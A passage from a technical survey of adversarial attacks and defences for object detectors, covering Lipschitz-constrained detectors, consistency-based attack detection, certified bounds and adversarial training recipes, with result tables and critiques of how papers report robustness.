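The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have L = 1 also has L = 1. LipSSD constrains the backbone and the classification head this way, except for one pooling layer with a constant of 3. It does not constrain the head that predicts box coordinates.

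The defence is part of the network that PGD differentiates, so an ordinary white-box attack already targets it. The gradients are small by design, but this isn't gradient masking, because an L2 attack normally divides the gradient by its length. Lébé and colleagues also built the layers so that gradients don't vanish on the way back to the pixels.

They tested LipSSD with six attacks on PASCAL VOC, along with SLipSSD, a variant that gives up some of the constraint for better clean accuracy. These are the AP50 scores:

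| Detector and L2 budget | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | DAG | TOG fabrication | TOG vanishing | TOG mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| LipSSD, 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SLipSSD, 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| SLipSSD, 5 | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |

The ordinary SSD collapses under all six attacks, so they pass the control. SLipSSD's scores also fall towards zero as the perturbation budget grows. The paper gives no results for the other checks, which are longer runs, restarts and transferred images, and it doesn't state the step size.

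The scores in the LipSSD row range from 16.6 to 52.0, and the robust AP can be no higher than the lowest. Using the lowest score also changes one of the paper's conclusions. Lébé and colleagues trained both SSD and SLipSSD on attacked images and report gains of up to 15 points for SLipSSD on attacks that weren't part of the training. The 15-point gain is on the mislabelling attack, where SLipSSD scores 53.7 and the ordinary SSD scores 38.4. But over all six attacks, SLipSSD's lowest score is 13.2 and the ordinary SSD's is 15.1, which puts the ordinary SSD slightly ahead.

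The budgets are small too. An L2 budget of 3 on a 300-by-300 image is about 1.5 pixel units per value when spread evenly. Lébé and colleagues used a budget of 1 on KITTI, a set of driving photographs they resized to 1024 by 1024, which is about 0.14 units per value. LipSSD's lowest score there was 65.3, and the ordinary SSD's was 20.9. Some real robustness is the most likely explanation for this large gain, but rounding to whole pixel values might partly erase perturbations this small.

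### Two networks that should agree

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, leave the detector as vulnerable as before and try to raise an alarm. They run an object detector and an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object, on the same image. A detection counts as consistent if both networks report the same class in the same place, with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. The score is

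C = 2 · (number of consistent detections) / (boxes from the detector + boxes from the segmentation network)

If the detector returns 8 boxes, the segmentation network returns 10, and 6 pairs match, C is 12/18, or 0.67. The system flags an image as attacked when C falls below a threshold.

The method flags 100% of attacked images according to the text, but 99.9% according to the table beside it. The figure is for a Faster R-CNN paired with a Mask R-CNN, attacked with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16, using only the Faster R-CNN's gradient. The table doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which is needed because a system can flag every attack by flagging every image. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean six false alarms a minute.

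The attacks pass the transfer check convincingly. On all eleven networks in the study, the network's own gradient left the lowest mAP. The budget sweep on the undefended Faster R-CNN looks less healthy:

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.2 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.18 |

The mAP falls to nearly zero at larger budgets, but at a budget of 4 the detector keeps 62% of its clean mAP. Li, Chen and Hu's 20-step attack reduced the mAP of an undefended Faster R-CNN from 40.5 to 0.0 at the same budget. The datasets differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the first attack is weak at small budgets. The paper reporting the 62% result gives no step size, so readers can't check whether the step size is the reason.

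The attacker could target the defence only in a second experiment, which used a different pair of networks. The mAP figures match a RetinaNet and a Mask R-CNN. A joint attack maximised the sum of both networks' losses. An adaptive attack added a term that rewards agreement between the two networks' proposals, with a weight β between 0 and 1:

L = β · L_agreement + (1 − β) · (L_detector + L_segmentation)

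| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation network only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

At β = 0.995, the defence still reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning a random attacked image scored lower than a random clean one 95% of the time. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit conclude that the defence is effective against the adaptive attack. However, the AUC fell as β rose, and, like an attacked AP, the 0.95 is only an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

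An attack that hides a single object would probably do much better against this defence. The digital attacks that Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested all try to ruin the whole output. Suppose both networks find the same ten objects on a clean image, and the attacker hides one pedestrian from the detector alone. Nine detections still match, so C is 18/19, or 0.95, which is above the clean average of 0.91. If the attacker hides the pedestrian from both networks, C is exactly 1. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit didn't test either case digitally. They did test a printed pattern that hid a stop sign from the detector, and the system logged an alert, but C would fall less in a scene with many other objects.

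### Certified bounds

A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a prediction by more than a stated amount, so a certified AP is a lower bound on the robust AP:

certified AP ≤ robust AP ≤ attacked AP

For a classifier, the Lipschitz constant L provides a certificate of robustness. A perturbation δ can change the gap between two raw scores by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, so if the top class leads by m, no perturbation shorter than m / (√2 · L) can change the label. A detector would also need a similar argument for its boxes and for NMS. LipSSD's box head has no Lipschitz constraint, and Lébé and colleagues claim no certificate.

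Median smoothing, which Chiang and others proposed for detectors in 2020, covers both boxes and classes. The detector runs on many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ, and the system reports the median of each output. A few wild values can drag an average anywhere, but they barely move a median. For any perturbation with an L2 length of at most ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the noisy outputs on the clean image:

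Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so with ε = σ these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the left edge of a car's box has a median of 200 pixels, a 16th percentile of 195 and an 84th of 206, no attack of that size can move the reported edge outside 195 to 206. Bounds on all four edges give a worst-case IoU. The guarantee holds with high probability, because the percentiles come from random samples, and it applies only to the smoothed detector, not the original.

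Lébé and colleagues note that the method ran the detector 2,000 times for one smoothed detection. The number of runs also limits ε. At ε = 3σ, the lower percentile is 0.13%, or fewer than three of the 2,000 runs, so the guarantee can't extend much further. If σ is 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, which is already heavy noise, the largest ε is about 0.75. That is about 0.17 pixel units per value when spread evenly over a 640-by-640 image. An L∞ budget of 8 allows a perturbation 46 times as long in L2 norm. Li, Chen and Hu likewise say that certified methods for detectors work only with "quite tiny perturbations".

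Later work has narrowed the problem to make it tractable. According to Lébé and colleagues, Cohen and others bounded the worst-case IoU for detectors that find a single object, and Nirala and Sarkar certified, under an L∞ limit, a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in 128 by 128 pixel crops. Neither approach yet extends to large detectors and datasets.

Doldo and colleagues point out that researchers still need to test certified detectors empirically to catch errors in the implementation. If an attack within the certified budget lowers AP below the certified value, the proof or the implementation is wrong.

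### What a paper has to report

Nguyen and colleagues found published attacks hard to compare because papers differ in their detectors, datasets, metrics and limits on the number of queries. Even the name of a detector isn't enough, since software libraries supply different pre-trained weights for the same design and sometimes update them. For someone else to reproduce a figure, a paper should state:

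- the exact weights, the clean AP, and the test images, including how the researchers drew any sample
- the IoU thresholds behind the AP, and the confidence and NMS thresholds in force during scoring
- the norm, ε and its pixel scale, the image size at which the limit applies, and whether the attack may change the padding
- every term of the loss with its weight, the reference labels, and any random sampling of candidates
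- the step size, the number of steps, the starting point, the number of restarts, the stopping rule, and whether the program keeps the last image or the best one
- which parts of the defence the gradient passes through, and how the attack handles random or non-differentiable parts
- the AP under each attack separately, with the same attacks on an undefended detector beside it

Releasing the code and trained weights matters as much as the list. Li, Chen and Hu could expose AARD because its developers had released both, but they couldn't do the same for an adversarially trained segmentation network because its developers had released neither.

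## The same loop inside adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack loop inside the training loop. The developer attacks each batch of training images using the detector's current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. Most of the robust detectors in the earlier comparisons were trained with some version of this procedure.

### The min-max objective

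Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average detection loss L small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even on the worst image in each epsilon-ball:

min over θ of the average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, true boxes; θ) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack returns. The formula is the same as for classifiers, with the detection loss in place of the classification loss. Zhang and Wang note that if an image has a single label and a single box covering the whole picture, the detector's formula reduces to the classifier's.

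Nobody can solve the inner maximization problem exactly, so adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the solution for every image in every epoch. Training a Faster R-CNN for 24 epochs on the 16,551 training images in PASCAL VOC takes about 397,000 forward and backward passes, and running ten steps of PGD before every update would raise that to 4.4 million. A 20-step PGD test on the 4,952 test images takes only about 99,000 passes.

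Evaluation needs the strongest attack available, because a weak one makes the detector look more robust than it is. Training can use a weaker attack, since a separate, stronger test can show whether the training worked. The weights also change after every batch, so a perturbation finely tuned to the current weights is soon out of date. Training attacks therefore tend to use very few, large steps, often as large as ε. A single step of ε/4 would leave three quarters of the perturbation budget unused. The detector may learn to resist only coarse attacks, and a test that also uses steps of ε won't reveal this.

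### One step on each task loss

Because the class and box gradients often pull a pixel in opposite directions, Zhang and Wang never add them together. Their 2019 algorithm builds one attacked image per loss and keeps the more harmful one:

1. Move every pixel value to a random point within ε of its clean value.
2. From there, take one signed step of size ε that raises the classification loss, and project the result onto the allowed set.
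3. From the same random point, take one signed step of size ε that raises the localisation loss, and project again.
4. Compute the total detection loss on both images and keep the image with the higher one.
5. Update the weights on the images kept for the batch.

The random start makes the training images more varied. With a budget of 8, a step of 8 from the clean image would move nearly every value 8 away from its clean value. With the random start, a value that begins at an offset of +3 and moves up is clipped to +8, but one that begins at −3 and moves up ends at +5. About half the values end at the edge of the ball and the rest inside it.

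Zhang and Wang compared this method with simpler ones on an SSD trained from scratch. These are the mAP scores on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8:

| Loss used for the training attack | Clean images | Classification-loss attack | Localisation-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Localisation loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
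| Each separately, keeping the more harmful image | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Maximising the total loss, the obvious way to extend a classifier's adversarial training to a detector, gave the lowest clean accuracy and the weakest resistance to the classification-loss attack. Zhang and Wang attribute this to conflict between the gradients of the classification and localisation losses.

### Balancing the classes during training

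Chen and colleagues' 2021 training method computes the perturbation with their capped, class-weighted loss but still updates the detector's weights with the ordinary detection loss.

A simpler variant caps an image's total class loss and total box loss. Training with a cap of 6 raised an SSD's mAP under a ten-step classification-loss attack from 17.3% to 21.8%, but lowered its clean mAP from 46.9% to 43.0%.

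The benefit of class balancing depends on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, the detector trained with balancing scored 22.4% under the classification-loss attack, and one trained with the capped loss but no balancing scored 22.9%. On COCO, balancing raised the score from 10.0% to 14.2%. Chen and colleagues explain that most VOC images contain too few classes for balancing to change much. The balanced COCO detector had a clean mAP of only 23.7%, compared with 45.1% for the undefended SSD.

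Li, Chen and Hu retrained both methods and tested them with smaller steps. On both the SSD and a Faster R-CNN, neither method clearly beat plain total-loss training, the approach that did worst in 2019. Zhang and Wang's lead of almost 11 points over total-loss training disappeared in these tests.

The smaller test steps may be only part of the reason. Li, Chen and Hu started adversarial training from a detector already trained on clean images, while Zhang and Wang started from random weights, and a bad training attack might do more harm in that setting.

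### Free adversarial training

Every attack step already runs the backward pass through the whole network to reach the pixels. The same pass can deliver the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost, but ordinary PGD training throws that gradient away at every step except the last. Shafahi and others proposed "free" adversarial training for classifiers in 2019 to make use of it. For detectors, Li, Chen and Hu run it like this, with the perturbation δ set to zero once, at the start of training:

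1. Take a batch of images and add the current δ.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and read off the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
4. Move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to ±ε.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the same batch until it has had m turns, then take the next batch and keep δ.

Each pass now produces one weight update and one attack step. To keep the total computation the same, the developer divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 4, a 24-epoch schedule becomes six epochs, and training uses each batch four times in a row. The first time a batch is used, δ is left over from the previous batch and is unrelated to the new images.

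The number of replays m controls a trade-off. These are the AP50 scores of a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with ordinary ten-step PGD training in the last row:

| Training method | Clean images | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Class-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Free, m = 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Free, m = 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 33.8 |
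| PGD, 10 steps of 2 | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 34.6 |

With four replays, free training matches PGD training to within a point in every column. Six replays do worse than four in every column, perhaps because the detector goes through the dataset only four times.

Li, Chen and Hu say the PGD run needs "20×" training time, where 1× is a standard 12-epoch schedule. The free run took 2×, so PGD training takes about ten times as long as free training. Counting passes gives nearly the same ratio, because ten attack steps and one update make 11 backward passes where free training needs one.

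Free training takes steps of the full ε, a size that was too coarse to expose AARD's weakness in testing. Steps of this size still worked for training, since the resulting detector withstood a 20-step test attack with step size 2 as well as a detector trained with step size 2 did.

Chen and colleagues also use free training, with four replays and steps of ε. They need two backward passes per update because the perturbation and the weights use different losses. *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* compares this with a ten-step version of Zhang and Wang's method, which needs 23 passes: ten for each loss, two to choose between the images and one for the update. By the same count, the one-step algorithm that Zhang and Wang published needs five. The class-weighted version ran only 3.19 times as fast as the ten-step method, although it needs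 11.5 times fewer backward passes, so the number of passes is a poor guide to training time.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers usually start a detector from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, then train the whole network on a much smaller detection dataset. In earlier work on robust detectors, adversarial training typically began only at that second stage. Li, Chen and Hu instead started with a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, ran free adversarial training on the whole detector, and trained the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate to preserve its robustness.

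Here is what that did to the three training attacks on the Faster R-CNN, with AP50 on clean images and under the classification-loss attack:

| Training attack | Earlier recipe: clean | Earlier recipe: attacked | Robust backbone: clean | Robust backbone: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 | 18.2 | 70.0 | 30.8 |
| Class-weighted loss | 58.2 | 19.1 | 69.0 | 32.2 |
| Total loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 69.7 | 32.2 |

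The new recipe adds about 13 points under attack, while changing the training attack moves the score by at most 1.4 points. On the SSD, which works at a lower resolution, the recipe adds 4.5 to 6.7 points. The recipe also improves clean accuracy, but adversarial training still lowers it by about 11 points from the undefended Faster R-CNN's 80.4, compared with about 22 points under the earlier recipe.

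The recipe changes the optimiser and the learning rate as well as the backbone. An ablation with total-loss training helps to separate them:

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean images | Classification-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet classifier | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Clean detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Clean detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
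| Robust ImageNet classifier | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Swapping the clean detector's backbone for the robust one adds 10 points by itself with SGD at the full learning rate, but only 1.2 with AdamW at the full rate. This is probably because AdamW at that rate overwrites most of what the backbone learned on ImageNet. A robust backbone is therefore the most useful ingredient, but only if later training leaves it largely intact.

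The frozen backbone row is the most informative. Its weights were never trained on attacked detection images, yet the detector ends up within 2.2 points of the best result, so most of the robustness comes from ImageNet pretraining. This also weakens the comparison between free and PGD training, because both runs started from the robust backbone, which accounts for much of their final score. Free training might fall further behind from a clean start, but Li, Chen and Hu didn't report that test.

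The new recipe's robustness is more plausibly due to the amount of data than to extra computation. Adversarial training seems to need a lot of images, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million, compared with about 118,000 in COCO. Li, Chen and Hu trained detectors with clean backbones for up to ten times as long, and the robustness levelled off far below that of the new recipe. Adversarial training on ImageNet does take three to four times as long as ordinary training, but they note that other teams have already published backbones trained this way.

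The result also holds on COCO and for other detector designs. At a budget of 4, the robust backbone raised AP50 under the classification-loss attack by 6.9 points on Faster R-CNN, 7.5 on FCOS and 9.3 on DN-DETR. The three detectors have very different heads but the same ResNet-50 backbone, and their scores ended up close, at 25.5, 25.2 and 27.7. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, which has a similar number of parameters but is more robust on ImageNet (48.8% against 36.4% under AutoAttack), added another 4.3 to 6.9 points.

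Li, Chen and Hu then moved computation from the head to the backbone by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and making each detector's head narrower or shallower. All three detectors gained about a point on clean images and 0.8 to 1.6 points under attack, and ran at least as fast as before. Li, Chen and Hu suggest that a perturbation's effect grows from layer to layer, so it is better to suppress it early, but they call this an intuition with only preliminary experimental support.

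### Mixing attacks with different goals

Winter and colleagues dropped the inner loop. They attacked the training images in advance and fine-tuned a YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN on them, which let them use attacks far too slow to run before every update, such as OSFD, which takes 44 seconds per image. When they combined attacks, they applied each one to a different set of images, so no image appeared twice.

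Training on either OSFD, which distorts internal features, or EBAD, which changes labels, left YOLOv3 exposed to the other. These are the mAP scores on PASCAL VOC, with the lowest score over eight attack settings in the last column:

| Fine-tuned on | Clean images | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
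| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Under each attack, the mixture scored within about a point of the model trained on that attack alone, and it lost only half a point of clean accuracy compared with OSFD alone. The pattern was the same for Faster R-CNN, whose lowest score was 62.1 with the mixture and 51.5 with OSFD alone. When a quarter of the training images were perturbed with CAA, the other relabelling attack, and the rest were clean, YOLOv3 gained only 2 points on clean images but lost 30 against OSFD, compared with training on CAA alone.

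The scores look too good. The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scored 73.9 under CAA at its weaker setting, slightly more than its 73.5 on clean images. An attack that follows the detector's current gradient should not improve its accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP under EBAD (ε = 10) from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the better match between training and test photographs, but a rise would also be expected if the test images had been computed for the original weights and were less effective against the new ones.

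The paper doesn't say whether the team recomputed the test attacks for each hardened detector. If they didn't, the scores measure resistance to transferred images and can't be compared with the 32.2 that Li, Chen and Hu measured with a fresh white-box attack. The case for mixing attacks still holds within the benchmark, because every detector faced the same kinds of attack. The benchmark didn't test whether a mixture also helps against PGD that uses the hardened detector's own gradient.

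### Whole-image training and visible patches

Training on an epsilon-ball prepares a detector for images inside that ball. A printed patch on a shirt covers a small area but can change the pixels it covers by 200 or more, far beyond a budget of 4 or 8. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *PBCAT* that whole-image adversarial training may therefore perform poorly against physical attacks, though they report that it gives some protection against patches.

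The training method combines patches with a faint perturbation of at most 4 over the whole image. It places a patch at a random position in each object's box, because a fixed position would let the detector use the patch to locate the box. It then divides the patch into small squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. Free training and a robust backbone keep the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

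Training on patches alone was not enough against clothing printed all over with an adversarial pattern. Doubling the patch size made the detector less robust, possibly because a large patch destroys most of the information about the object. A Faster R-CNN trained with the combined perturbation detected people with an AP of 60.2% and 56.4% against two clothing patterns designed to hide the wearer. The first score was 29.7 points above the best earlier defence.
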